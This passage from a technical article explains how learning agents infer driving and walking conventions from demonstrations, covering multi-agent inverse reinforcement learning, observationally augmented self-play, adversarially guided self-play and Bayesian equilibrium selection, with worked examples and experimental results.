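Regularisation therefore makes the equilibrium unique only when βc is at most 2, and in that equilibrium half of all meetings end in a collision. In any country with a recognisable convention, βc must be greater than 2. For example, if one driver in 1,000 keeps to the wrong side, the equation gives βc ≈ 6.9. Both conventions are then equilibria, so regularisation does not remove the problem of choosing between them.

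The published version of the paper sets no lower limit on λ. It cites a 2021 paper by Leonardos and colleagues on multi-agent competition to support its claim that the equilibrium is unique. In a single game where one player's gain is the other's loss, entropy regularisation leaves exactly one equilibrium, however small the bonus. Driving is not such a game, because both drivers lose in a collision.

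The same limit applies to stag hunts. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. With noise parameters of 0.5 and 1, the hunters choose stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89. Those figures fit if the parameters multiply the payoffs, as β does here, and the game then has only one equilibrium. If both hunters instead have a precision of 4, the game has three equilibria, with stag probabilities of about 0.03, 0.13 and 1.

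Noise can still help a learner in another way, by making the recordings cover more situations. A driver who makes mistakes sometimes does things that a perfect follower of the convention never would. Freihaut and Ramponi found in simple games that rewards inferred from noisy equilibria introduced no new equilibria in which players always choose the same action. These rewards also correlated more closely with the true ones than rewards inferred from ordinary Nash equilibria did. Both advantages come from the broader data and do not depend on the equilibrium being unique.

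### What noisy drivers reveal

With the two-weight reward, the equation for noisy drivers becomes

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β[w₁(2p − 1) + w₂].

If β = 1 and 97.9 per cent of a country's drivers keep right, the left-hand side is 3.83, so 0.957w₁ + w₂ = 3.83. This is more informative than the inequality w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, but one equation cannot determine two unknowns. It holds if drivers care only about matching each other (w₁ = 4, w₂ = 0), and also if they care only about being on the right (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 3.83).

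A second country where 2.1 per cent keep right gives −0.957w₁ + w₂ = −3.83. Adding the two equations gives w₂ = 0, so w₁ = 4. Two countries where a few drivers break the convention therefore determine the weights exactly, whereas two where every driver obeyed it gave only w₁ ≥ |w₂|. As before, drivers must have the same reward in both countries, and the learner must know β, since doubling β and halving both weights gives the same traffic.

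Players with different amounts of noise can serve a similar purpose. In the stag hunt with probabilities of 0.78 and 0.89, the two hunters face partners with different habits, which gives two equations about one shared reward. Solving them recovers the advantage of about 3 for matching a partner who hunts stag and about 1 for matching one who hunts hare. This works only because the example assumes that the hunters have identical rewards and the learner knows how noisy each of them is.

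The estimate also depends heavily on rare mistakes. Freihaut and Ramponi show how many samples are enough to recover a good set of rewards if the learner can query a simulator about any situation. This number grows in proportion to 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability with which an expert takes any action. 1/Δ⁴ is 10,000 if one driver in ten strays, and a trillion if one in 1,000 does. This is an upper bound, so a learner may need far fewer samples, but it suggests that rewards are hardest to infer where drivers follow the convention most closely.

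Freihaut and Ramponi also identify a class of games in which a learner can recover the reward itself, up to a constant, given suitable data from two environments. They assume that the reward is linearly separable, meaning it is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the other player's. In the driving game, keeping right would then have the same advantage whatever the other driver does. But the advantage is w₁ + w₂ if the other driver keeps right and w₂ − w₁ if the other driver keeps left, and these are equal only if w₁ = 0. The assumption therefore excludes drivers who want to avoid collisions.

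### Prediction by maximum entropy

Waugh and colleagues proposed a way to predict behaviour without first choosing a single reward. They describe every outcome by a list of features and assume that a player's reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. They measure rationality by regret, the average amount a player would gain by following a rule such as "whenever I would have kept right, keep left instead". A prediction is acceptable if it has no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are. They choose the acceptable prediction with the highest entropy, because it adds the fewest assumptions.

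Waugh and colleagues prove that this test is equivalent to a simpler one, which uses, for each rule, the average change in the features that would result from following it. Every change calculated from the prediction must be a weighted average of the changes calculated from the data.

The driving game is not in their paper, but the derivation below applies their definitions to it. Suppose everyone in the data keeps right and the only feature is whether the drivers' choices match.

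1. In the data, switching from right to left turns every match into a mismatch, a change of −1. Switching from left to right never happens, because nobody is on the left, so its change is 0.
2. Acceptable predictions therefore have changes between −1 and 0.
3. Now try the prediction that all four combinations of sides are equally likely. Switching from right to left loses a match in one combination and gains one in another, so the change is −¼ + ¼ = 0. Switching from left to right also gives 0.
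4. Since 0 is in the permitted range, the prediction is acceptable. No other distribution over four outcomes has a higher entropy, so the method selects it.

The method predicts collisions in half of all meetings, even though the recordings contain none. It rightly infers nothing about which side drivers use, because the match feature does not distinguish left from right. But it also fails to infer that drivers coordinate, because choosing a side by coin toss has zero regret.

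Adding a feature for being on one's own right changes the result completely. Each change is now a pair, with the match feature first.

1. In the data, switching from right to left gives (−1, −1), and switching from left to right gives (0, 0).
2. Every weighted average of these pairs has the form (−x, −x), with x between 0 and 1, so neither entry can be positive.
3. Under any prediction, switching from left to right raises the own-right feature by the probability that the driver was on the left. That rise must be 0, so the driver is never on the left.
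4. The same holds for the other driver, so both always keep right.

This prediction is perfect in the country that supplied the data, but it depends little on collisions. A driver who cares only about being on the right has no regret in the data. The prediction must also leave such a driver without regret, so it cannot include any driving on the left.

If half the recordings instead come from a left-driving country, switching from right to left changes the match and own-right features by (−½, −½), and switching from left to right changes them by (−½, ½). In any weighted average of these changes, the own-right feature changes by no more than the match feature falls. Let a be the predicted probability that both drivers keep right and m the probability that this driver keeps right while the other keeps left. Switching this driver from right to left lowers the own-right feature by a + m and the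 match feature by a − m. So a + m can be at most a − m, and since m can't be negative, it must be 0. The same argument rules out the other kind of mismatch.

The rest of the constraints leave only the prediction that both drivers keep right half the time and both keep left the other half. The drivers never collide and favor neither side. To act on this prediction, however, they need a common signal, such as the name of the country, that tells them which side to keep to.

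Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each chose one of four routes home, giving more than 16,000 possible outcomes. The features included travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped. The method came close to its best accuracy with 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations.

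They also changed the game after training and measured the prediction error. Uniform guessing scored about 6.8, and the true behaviour scored about 2.7.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Maximum-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| A fuel shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The inferred preferences transferred well because minutes and litres mean the same thing on a new road. This is not true of a feature such as "own right", whose value to a driver depends on who else is on the road.

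### Adversarial and single-agent methods

Once the adversarial imitation described earlier has succeeded, its discriminator gives the same output for everything the experts do, so it is of little use as a reward elsewhere. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) tried to recover a reusable reward in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, the method extends maximum-entropy IRL to several agents who respond to each other noisily, and it returns a single reward function instead of the whole feasible set.

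Adversarial IRL obtains the reward by restricting the discriminator to the form

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π),

where π is the probability that the learner's policy gives to an action and f is a function that training adjusts. When the discriminator can no longer tell learner from expert, D is ½, so exp(f) = π and f is the logarithm of the experts' own action probability.

Suppose that in a single meeting each driver independently keeps right with probability 0.98. Then f is −0.02 for keeping right and −3.91 for keeping left, whichever side the other driver takes. This corresponds to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 3.89 in the two-weight reward, which wrongly explains the whole convention as a preference for keeping right. Restricting f to depend only on whether the drivers match would avoid this mistake, but f would then have the same value when both keep left as when both keep right.

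IRL is often scored by correlating the recovered reward with the true one, as Freihaut and Ramponi do in their experiments. This score can be misleading when it comes from a single country. Suppose the true reward is for matching the other driver's side, but the recovered reward is for being on the right. The correlation between them is 0.69 over meetings in the country just described, 0 over the four combinations of sides weighted equally, and −0.69 in the mirror-image country, where 98 per cent keep left.

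Other methods avoid some of the difficulty by changing the problem. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) divide it into several single-agent tasks, where one agent responds to the fixed behaviour of the others. A driver surrounded by right-keeping cars then acts the same way whether the reward is for avoiding those cars or for keeping right. Freihaut and Ramponi credit Fu and colleagues with first noting that observing only one equilibrium is a limitation. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which a learner can identify the reward uniquely, along with guarantees for limited data. Their results apply only to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, which excludes two drivers who both want to avoid a crash.

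### A robot that learned on which side to pass

Pedestrians also have to choose a side when they meet, usually without a law that sets one. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially compliant mobile robot navigation via inverse reinforcement learning*, learned this behaviour from people and used it to steer a robot.

Kretzschmar and colleagues modelled the side on which walkers pass each other separately from the other things walkers care about. One set of features covers travel time, speed, acceleration and closeness to people and walls. Another feature measures how the line between two people turns as they pass, and is positive if they pass on the right and negative if they pass on the left. The model computes a weighted sum of the features for each joint set of paths, and the probability of those paths falls exponentially as the sum rises. Training adjusts the weights until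 the average features of the model's paths match those of the recorded paths.

Suppose two people meet in an open corridor where the paths on the left and the right are equally convenient. If 80 per cent of recorded pairs pass on the right, the model must give passing on the right a reward ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than passing on the left. If 80 per cent pass on the left, the difference is reversed. The weights for speed and clearance can stay the same in both cases, because the model uses one set for both sides. Kretzschmar and colleagues say that the side-dependent part of the model can learn cultural preferences for passing on a specific side.

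Clearance corresponds to w₁ in the driving game, and the passing side to w₂. An observer who sees only one population can separate the two more easily with pedestrians than with drivers. On an empty path, a pedestrian who wants only to reach a door walks straight to it, and moves aside when somebody approaches. A pure taste for the right would make that pedestrian veer right on the empty path as well. Car drivers keep right even on empty roads, so watching them there does not help in the same way, though watching a narrow lane where everyone drives in the middle until another car appears might.

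The researchers had two sets of recordings. The first lasted an hour and showed four people reading and memorising newspaper articles at numbered points in a test area, then all walking to their next points at a signal. The reading was meant to distract them from how they walked. The second covered 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. The model predicted people's positions more accurately than three earlier methods on parts of the recordings held back from training. Ten volunteers then judged animated paths. They took 68 per cent of the model's paths for human, compared with 35 per cent of those from a standard pedestrian model that treats people's motives as forces. They recognised 79 per cent of the real human paths as human.

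The team also ran the model on a robotic wheelchair. In one trial, the wheelchair and a pedestrian approached an obstacle in a corridor from opposite directions, and the pedestrian kept to the side the wheelchair had planned to use. The wheelchair recalculated the likely paths and changed sides to give way. Like the robot arms in the earlier experiment, it was moving slowly enough to correct a wrong prediction.

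The accuracy tests used held-back recordings of the same groups of people, so they measured how well the model handled new encounters between people with the same habits. They did not test it on people who pass on the other side. The model's design suggests that the side weight would be wrong for those people, but that the rest would probably still be useful.

### Taking a reward abroad

A learner that infers a reward from right-driving data can treat the side as part of what drivers want, or it can treat the wish to match other drivers as the whole reward and the side as a fact about the local equilibrium. The table compares three rewards, with a true loss of 100 for each collision and no other losses. A driver without local information is assumed to choose the best joint policy under its reward, and to toss a coin if two are equally good. An informed driver knows that everyone around it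 keeps left.

| Inferred reward | Loss in a right-driving country, uninformed | Loss in a left-driving country, uninformed | Loss in a left-driving country, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| w₁ = 100, w₂ = 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| w₁ = 100, w₂ = 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A reward that includes a preference for the home country's side reproduces the original data perfectly, and a company that tested its cars only at home would prefer it. In a country that drives on the other side, a car with this reward collides with everyone it meets. Giving it information about the local traffic makes no difference, because its reward doesn't depend on what other drivers do. The symmetric reward in the last row looks worst at home because a car with that reward collides half the time, in either country, until it learns which side people use. After that, it never collides.

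The middle row seems to combine the two, since a slight preference for the right is enough to choose a side at home, and knowledge of the local convention overrides it abroad. Without that knowledge, a car with this reward is no safer in Britain than one that only prefers the right. A designer also might not notice that the car defaults to the home convention until it crosses a border.

The choice between these rewards matters less if a car will never leave the country where the recordings were made, since copying the majority would then work as well in ordinary encounters between cars. IRL is more useful where the roads change but the reasons for driving carefully do not. The reward should then represent how bad a collision is and how much time is worth, and the car should learn which side to drive on by watching local drivers.

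## Using a few demonstrations to select the equilibrium

Given how bad a collision is and how much time is worth, a car can compute which ways of driving are equilibria before it encounters any traffic. It then needs demonstrations only to identify which equilibrium the local drivers play, and a handful may be enough.

### Exact inference

The most direct method is to list the equilibria, calculate how probable each one makes the recorded actions, and choose the likeliest. For the driving game the list has two entries, keeping left and keeping right. (It can omit the coin-tossing equilibrium, because no population would stay there.) Suppose that 5 per cent of drivers take the wrong side by mistake under either convention, and that the newcomer starts with even odds. After one car on the right, Bayes' rule gives

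P(right convention) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

Every car on the right multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and every car on the left divides them by 19. The order of the cars makes no difference. With c = 100, the newcomer's position is as follows:

| Cars seen | Odds on the right convention | Confidence | Expected loss from keeping right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 |
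| One right | 19 to 1 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Two right | 361 to 1 | 99.7% | 5.2 |
| Two right, one left | 19 to 1 | 95% | 9.5 |
| One right, one left | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 |

A contrary observation cancels the evidence from exactly one earlier car. The expected loss never falls below 5, because local drivers make mistakes no matter how sure the newcomer is of their convention.

A newcomer with a strong prior opinion needs slightly more data. One who arrives 90 per cent sure that people drive on the left becomes 68 per cent sure that they drive on the right after seeing one car on the right, and 98 per cent sure after seeing two.

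The calculation assumes that drivers err independently. If three cars in a right-driving country pull out around the same parked lorry, a newcomer who notes only which side each car is on will calculate odds of 6,859 to 1 in favour of the left convention. The newcomer can avoid this error by considering how likely each action is in its situation. Behind a parked lorry, a car on the left is about equally likely under both conventions, so it should hardly change the odds.

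In a single meeting, this method picks the same side as copying the majority. Knowing the payoffs helps more when there are several situations. Suppose sides are labeled north and south, and a newcomer has seen only eastbound cars, all on the south side. The newcomer might conclude that every car keeps to the south. But oncoming cars would then collide, so that rule is not an equilibrium. The only remaining convention puts westbound cars on the north side. Knowing the payoffs thus lets the newcomer reject a false analogy that, in Lewis's account, could be excluded only by observing more varied precedents.

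### Observationally augmented self-play

For longer games, Lerer and Peysakhovich state the same idea as a constrained problem. Given demonstrations D, where Dᵢ holds the recorded actions of player i, find the policies that

maximise Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ in Dᵢ log πᵢ(a | s), subject to πᵢ being a best response to π₋ᵢ for every player i.

Without the constraint, this is behavioural cloning. The constraint discards every set of policies that is not an equilibrium, and it applies in all situations, including those that never occur in normal traffic. It can therefore fill some of the gaps that cloning leaves, but not all of them, because two equilibria may agree on everything in the recordings and still differ elsewhere.

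Listing the equilibria is impractical in all but simple games. Observationally augmented self-play (OSP) instead trains agents together in a simulator and uses the demonstrations to pull them towards the observed equilibrium. Each agent adjusts its policy to increase

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ in Dᵢ log πᵢ(a | s),

where Jᵢ is its expected reward in the game and λ is the weight on imitation. (The paper prints the imitation term as an addition to a loss, which would push agents away from the data if they minimised it. The version here follows the method as the text describes it.)

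In the earlier example of gradient learning, two drivers started at p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, with c = 1, moved by a tenth of the gradient at each step, and ended up on the left. If each driver is now given one demonstration of keeping right, with λ = 0.1, Driver 1's gradient changes from 2q − 1 to 2q − 1 + 0.1/p, because the derivative of log p is 1/p. Driver 2's gradient changes in the same way.

| Step | p | q | p + q − 1 |
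|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.565 | 0.397 | −0.038 |
| 4 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.137 |

By step 4, p + q is above 1, so the drivers would now settle on driving on the right without further demonstrations. The demonstrations only had to move them across the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

### Equilibria that the data create

A weak pull toward the demonstrations does not bring every pair to the right. If both drivers start at 0.2 and λ is still 0.1, they settle at a probability of 0.138 of keeping right, where the game's push to the left balances the demonstrations' push to the right. This is not an equilibrium of the real game, since the best response to a driver who usually keeps left is to keep left every time. In this example the resting point disappears once λ exceeds c/8, and every pair then ends on the right.

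Lerer and Peysakhovich warn of the same danger with a different example. Five agents each choose A or B and earn one point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If no agent randomises, the game has two equilibria, one where all choose A and one where all choose B. If the data force one agent to choose A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four choose B. Each of the four earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching. The fifth earns 0 and would earn 4 by switching to B, but it is constrained to choose A.

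Their remedy is to reduce λ towards zero during training, so that by the end only the game's rewards matter. This removes the artificial equilibria but does not guarantee that training reaches the correct equilibrium. The two drivers stuck at 0.138 would move to the left as λ shrank, because they never crossed the boundary. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ fixed at 1 in their experiments and still obtained policies that fitted the existing groups, so few training runs probably ended at any artificial equilibria.

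### The theorem

The theoretical result concerns best-response dynamics, a simpler procedure than OSP in which two players take turns replacing their whole policy with a best response to the other's current one. The starting policy is chosen at random, and wherever its action differs from a recorded one, the recorded action is used instead. The players then continue as usual. Since the demonstrations change only the starting point, they cannot create new equilibria.

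Let A be the observed equilibrium. One policy is weakly closer to A than another if, in every situation, it takes either the same action as the other policy or A's action. A game has Markov strategic complements if moving one player's policy closer to A never moves the other player's best response further from A. Intuitively, the more one player follows a convention, the more reason the other has to follow it.

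Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if a game has this property and best-response dynamics always converge, every starting point that led to A without data still leads there with data. They also prove that there is at least one situation whose demonstration adds new starting points that lead to A.

The proof has two steps.

1. Take a start that reaches A after k rounds of best responses, and overwrite part of it with recorded actions. The new start is weakly closer to A, so by the complements property its best response is too, and so is the reply to that. After k rounds the original sequence has arrived at A. The new sequence must be weakly closer to A than A itself, which means that it has also arrived.
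2. Take a start that does not lead to A, and change its actions to A's one situation at a time. The last policy in this series is A, which does lead to A, so some single change must have crossed the boundary. A demonstration of that situation makes the same change.

How much demonstrations help depends on how closely the situations are linked. Suppose a road has three stretches with an oncoming car on each, and a policy names a side for each stretch. If changing sides between stretches is worse than a collision, a driver's best response is to stay on whichever side the other driver uses on at least two stretches. Four of the eight possible starting policies then lead to keeping right throughout. A demonstration of driving on the right on one stretch raises this to six, and demonstrations on two stretches raise it to all eight.

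If changing sides carries no penalty, each stretch is a separate driving game, and one start in eight leads to driving on the right on all three stretches. One demonstration raises this to two in eight, and two demonstrations raise it to four in eight, so the learner needs to see every stretch. The theorem holds in both cases, but a few observations determine the whole convention only where the situations depend on each other.

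The complements property can also fail. Suppose again that changing sides lowers a driver's payoff, but that drivers can also pull over and wait, which lowers it less than one collision does. If a driver keeps left throughout, the partner's best response is to keep left too, but if the driver keeps right on part of the road and left on the rest, the partner's best response is to pull over. Partly conforming to the keep-right convention therefore moves the partner away from both conventions.

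The theorem does not cover OSP, because OSP trains neural networks by gradient steps and keeps the imitation term throughout. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept this term, rather than only initialising the networks from the data, because a network can generalise from a few recorded situations only after it has learned something about the game. The theorem gives reason to expect OSP to work, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

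### Traffic, language and hunting

The traffic experiment put ten agents on a grid. Each started at a random edge and could move in four directions or stand still. It saw only the direction of its goal and the agents nearby. It earned 1 for reaching a goal and then received a new goal. It lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Training lasted 800,000 episodes. The researchers raised the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training, because otherwise agents could get stuck never moving.

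To test OSP, Lerer and Peysakhovich took a left-driving or right-driving group produced by self-play and trained new agents with a few demonstrations from it. They then placed a single new agent among nine established drivers. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for OSP agents to adopt the group's convention. The new agent's reward came close to that of an agent trained with the group. Cloning from the same 20 observations produced poor drivers, since 20 moves contain little information about how to find a goal or avoid a car. OSP agents learned those skills in the simulator and needed the data only to choose a side.

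A second experiment had many more possible conventions. A speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. Assigning a different symbol to each landmark gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages. Seeing the symbol for one landmark leaves 342 of them, seeing two leaves 18, and seeing all three leaves one. If each observation shows a random landmark, a learner needs 5.5 observations on average to see all three.

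Cloning was enough to train a good speaker, whose policy is just a list of three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also has to steer. OSP trained successful listeners with relatively few observations.

In the third experiment, one equilibrium gave higher rewards than the other. Two agents on an eight-by-eight grid could collect plants worth 1 each or step on a stag together for 5 each, while an agent that reached the stag alone got nothing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt the stag in any run. Early in training, each agent's partner is too unskilled to hunt with, so collecting plants yields more reward and both agents settle on it. To get partners that hunted, the researchers had to change the training rewards, giving nothing for plants and 0.1 for reaching the stag alone.

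With a moderate number of demonstrations from these hunters, OSP often learned to hunt under the original rewards, and it then earned more than agents that had trained together without data. Demonstrations can therefore lead training to an equilibrium that self-play alone would almost never find. This is harder than choosing a side of the road, since self-play finds left and right equally often.

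In all three experiments, the established agents were machines that consistently followed one convention, so they nearly satisfied the assumption that the partners play an equilibrium, but people may not. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies the combination to human driving.

### Adding observations without their situations

OSP requires a record of the situation in which each driver acted. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, argue that this information can be hard to collect. A French driver in England can see that cars keep left without knowing what each English driver saw or intended. Their method, ASP, uses a few paired observations (a situation with its action) and many unpaired ones (actions alone).

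The loss has three terms:

L = L(self-play) + λ₀ L(paired data) + λ₁ L(unpaired data).

The first two serve the same purpose as in OSP. The third uses a discriminator, as in the adversarial imitation described earlier, but this one receives only the actions. It therefore cannot distinguish the agent from the local population if the agent takes each action as often as the population does, even if the agent does so in the wrong situations.

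Tucker and colleagues count how many policies remain. With S equally likely situations and A possible actions, there are Aˢ policies that do not randomise. If the data show that action i makes up a share pᵢ of the total, the number that fit is

S! / [(p₁S)! (p₂S)! … (p_A S)!].

The number is smallest when the population always takes the same action and largest when it takes all of them equally often.

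For the driving game, the value of unpaired data therefore depends on the frame. Two stretches of road and two headings make four situations and 2⁴ = 16 policies. If the data record each driver's own side, every entry is "right" and only one policy fits. If they record the side as north or south, half the entries are north and 4!/(2! 2!) = 6 policies fit, including both driving on the left and driving on the right. Self-play without the data would narrow the choice further, to the four policies that avoid head-on collisions.

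The experiments used tasks with more complicated codes. In one, a speaker directed another agent to a target by sending it a list of 128 numbers at each of 40 steps. New agents had 4,096 unpaired messages and up to six paired observations of the established speaker. With two, three or four paired observations, ASP worked significantly better with the established partner than either OSP or cloning. With one or none, it did not have this advantage, because the agent could not learn from the discriminator which message belonged to which position.

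An experiment on handwritten digits showed the same ambiguity. One network compressed each image into a short code, and a separately trained network had to reconstruct the image from it. Without paired data, ASP copied the overall arrangement of the codes but assigned them to the wrong digits. In a third task, where three agents had to pull levers in an agreed order, ASP again did better than OSP with four, six or eight paired observations. In each of the three tasks, for at least one amount of paired data, ASP did as well as the other methods did with twice as much.

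Too few unpaired observations can make the results worse. If the only recorded action were one driver pulling over, the discriminator would reward agents for always pulling over. Tucker and colleagues had a milder form of this problem early in development. They could detect it because the agents fooled the discriminator while their self-play performance fell, and they corrected it by adding unpaired data and giving the discriminator less weight.

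### Inferring the equilibrium during an encounter

OSP and ASP choose a convention before the agent meets anyone. An agent can also consider several equilibria and choose between them while it watches its partner. This belongs to the field of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with strangers without practising first. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes the traditional approach as Bayesian updating over a list of possible partner types.

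Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, apply this approach to a robot moving among people. The robot knows everyone's goals and costs but not which equilibrium the people have in mind. Its method works as follows:

1. Choose many starting strategies at random, and let a solver turn each into a nearby equilibrium. Each result is called a particle.
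2. At every time step, use each particle to predict where everyone will be next.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observed positions, assuming normally distributed errors around the prediction.
4. Merge particles that describe the same equilibrium.
5. Follow the robot's part in the equilibrium with the greatest weight.

The calculation for parked observers also applies to small movements instead of whole choices of side. Suppose two equilibria predict positions 0.2 metres apart and people deviate from the predicted position by about 0.2 metres. A reading exactly at one equilibrium's predicted position multiplies that equilibrium's odds by exp(0.2²/(2 × 0.2²)) ≈ 1.65. Six such readings multiply the odds by 20, about as much as one car did in the earlier calculation. At ten readings a second, this takes 0.6 seconds, or longer if a person's deviations persist from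 one reading to the next, because the readings are then not independent.

The robot acts on the most likely equilibrium rather than an average of several. Peters and colleagues note that such an average is usually not something a person would do. On a road, that average could mean driving in the middle.

In a simulation with three players, the solver found eight kinds of equilibrium. In two of them, the players all circled each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, they crossed one at a time, each equilibrium having a different order. Over 100 simulations, all three players had lower costs when the robot inferred the equilibrium than when it picked one at random. With 50 particles, the method ran in real time after the first step. With five players and 150 particles, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, much too slow for a robot that had to act every tenth of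 a second.

The simulated people always agreed with each other on an equilibrium, so the robot only had to join them. It also could not infer an equilibrium that its random starts had missed. *MultiNash-PF* (Bhatt, Askari and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of missed equilibria. In one game, two agents swapped places around an obstacle. The game had six equilibria, and a solver with random starts needed 18.6 runs on average to find them all. (If each were equally easy to find, the average would be 14.7, so some were evidently harder.) MultiNash-PF first searches roughly for promising paths and then runs the solver once for each, which halved the total time.

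Bhatt and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot with a person walking towards it. The robot calculated two equilibria, one in which both yielded to their right and one in which both yielded to their left. It compared the person's path with each and committed to one only when the path was clearly closer to it. The person chose a side at random in each of ten trials, and the robot passed safely every time.

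Waiting for the other agent to commit works only if that agent does. Two identical machines might both wait, or both move the same way. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) illustrates a related problem, in which two agents plan separately and settle on different equilibria. The pursuer plans for its target to turn right, but the target plans to turn left. The suggested remedy is for each agent to spread its particles over several equilibria.

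In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each agent a number, called an opinion, whose sign stands for one of two equilibria. Each agent continuously updates its opinion based on the other's movements. An opinion of zero is unstable, like choosing a side by coin toss in the driving game, so a small difference between the agents grows until they settle on a matching pair of roles.

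They tested this in a narrow corridor, where one of two cars had to pull into a side space. The cars could commit in advance to outcome A or outcome B, give priority to whichever car was closer to the narrow part, or use opinions. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that succeeded.

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2: A | Vehicle 2: B | Vehicle 2: priority rule | Vehicle 2: opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
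| A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Priority rule | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two cars with the same priority rule still failed in 24 runs, mostly when they were almost equally close and judged the distances differently. The perfect scores for opinions depend on partners that are willing to play one of the two equilibria. The method also handles only two agents at a time and choices between two options.

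In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) consider partners that can follow more than one convention. An agent trained only with inflexible partners learns to defer, even when its partner would switch to a better convention. They therefore add training partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others, so that the agent learns to test what its partner can do and then lead or follow. When paired with partners that knew several conventions, their agents outperformed existing methods.

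Suppose the current convention gives a reward of 1 per round and a better one gives 2, and that testing whether the partner can switch means giving up one round's reward. Over 21 rounds, testing raises the expected total reward if the chance that the partner can switch is more than 5 per cent. On the road, the two sides are equally good and a failed test is a head-on collision, so a newcomer should follow the existing convention.

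Inference during an encounter suits slower choices, such as who goes first at a narrow bridge. An agent can combine the two methods by learning which side to drive on from recorded traffic in advance and the rest from live observation.

### Partners who play no equilibrium

All of these methods look for the best match among equilibria, so they can go wrong if the partners are not playing one. In the earlier stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 1.5 and a hare 1, so hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than two thirds of the time. Suppose the partner hunts the stag 60 per cent of the time, which is not an equilibrium, and the learner sees stag hunting in six of ten observations. A learner that considers only the two pure conventions, each with 5 per cent mistakes, puts the odds at 361 to 1 in favour of the stag convention. It hunts the stag and earns 0.9 on average.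 A learner that chose its best response to the observed frequencies would have hunted the hare and earned 1.

### Mixed populations

The same ten observations would mislead a newcomer on a road where only 60 per cent of drivers keep right. Keeping right is still the better choice, but the newcomer expects to lose 5.2 per meeting and actually loses 40. Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, so the newcomer must also check how probable the observations are under each one to find out whether they all fit badly. If the convention is to keep right and 5 per cent of drivers err, the chance of seeing exactly four left-keeping cars in ten is about 1 in 1,000. If 60 per cent of drivers keep right, it is 1 in 4. Adding "no settled convention" to the list would let the newcomer respond by slowing down or staying off the road.

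OSP can also fail when the data are mixed. If both drivers in the gradient example get one demonstration from each side, the imitation term pulls each of them towards keeping right half the time. When λ is greater than c/4, this pull is stronger than the game's push away from the middle, and training ends with both drivers choosing sides at random with equal probability, the worst equilibrium of the game. Gradually reducing λ would let them leave this equilibrium, but chance would decide which side they went to. The data need a label for the country, as with cloning from British and French recordings.

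### When the convention changes

A learner that assumes the convention is permanent can become too confident to notice a change. After seeing 100 more cars on the right than on the left, it would need to see 100 left-keeping cars to return to even odds. It can avoid this by allowing for a small chance of change before each observation. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, its confidence that people drive on the right never rises much above 99.9 per cent before the next car, and three left-keeping cars in a row reduce it to about 12 per cent. This causes occasional false alarms, because three drivers in a row will err by chance about once in 8,000 sets of three.

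Experiments with changing partners support continuing to consider other hypotheses. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), an agent kept a distribution over what its partner could do. When the partner's abilities changed after five tasks, the agent dropped its old beliefs, and its estimates came close to the new abilities. *CooT* (2025) tested a learned model in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, by replacing its partner with one that had different habits. The model recovered in 3.67 episodes on average and never needed more than six.

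A few bad episodes are tolerable in a kitchen, but a collision is not an acceptable way for a driver to learn that the convention has changed. The driver has to detect the change by watching others or hear of it in advance. In Sweden, an agent that knew the official timetable could have treated a change as almost impossible on the Saturday and almost certain at five o'clock on the Sunday morning, before seeing any car on the right.

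## Tests on recorded traffic and in real cars

A company that takes its self-driving cars to another country can look up which side people drive on, but not how large a gap local drivers expect when they merge or how long they wait before pulling out. These habits are conventions too, and researchers have tested whether cars that otherwise learn by self-play can learn them from a small amount of human driving data.

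### Conventions that nobody wrote down

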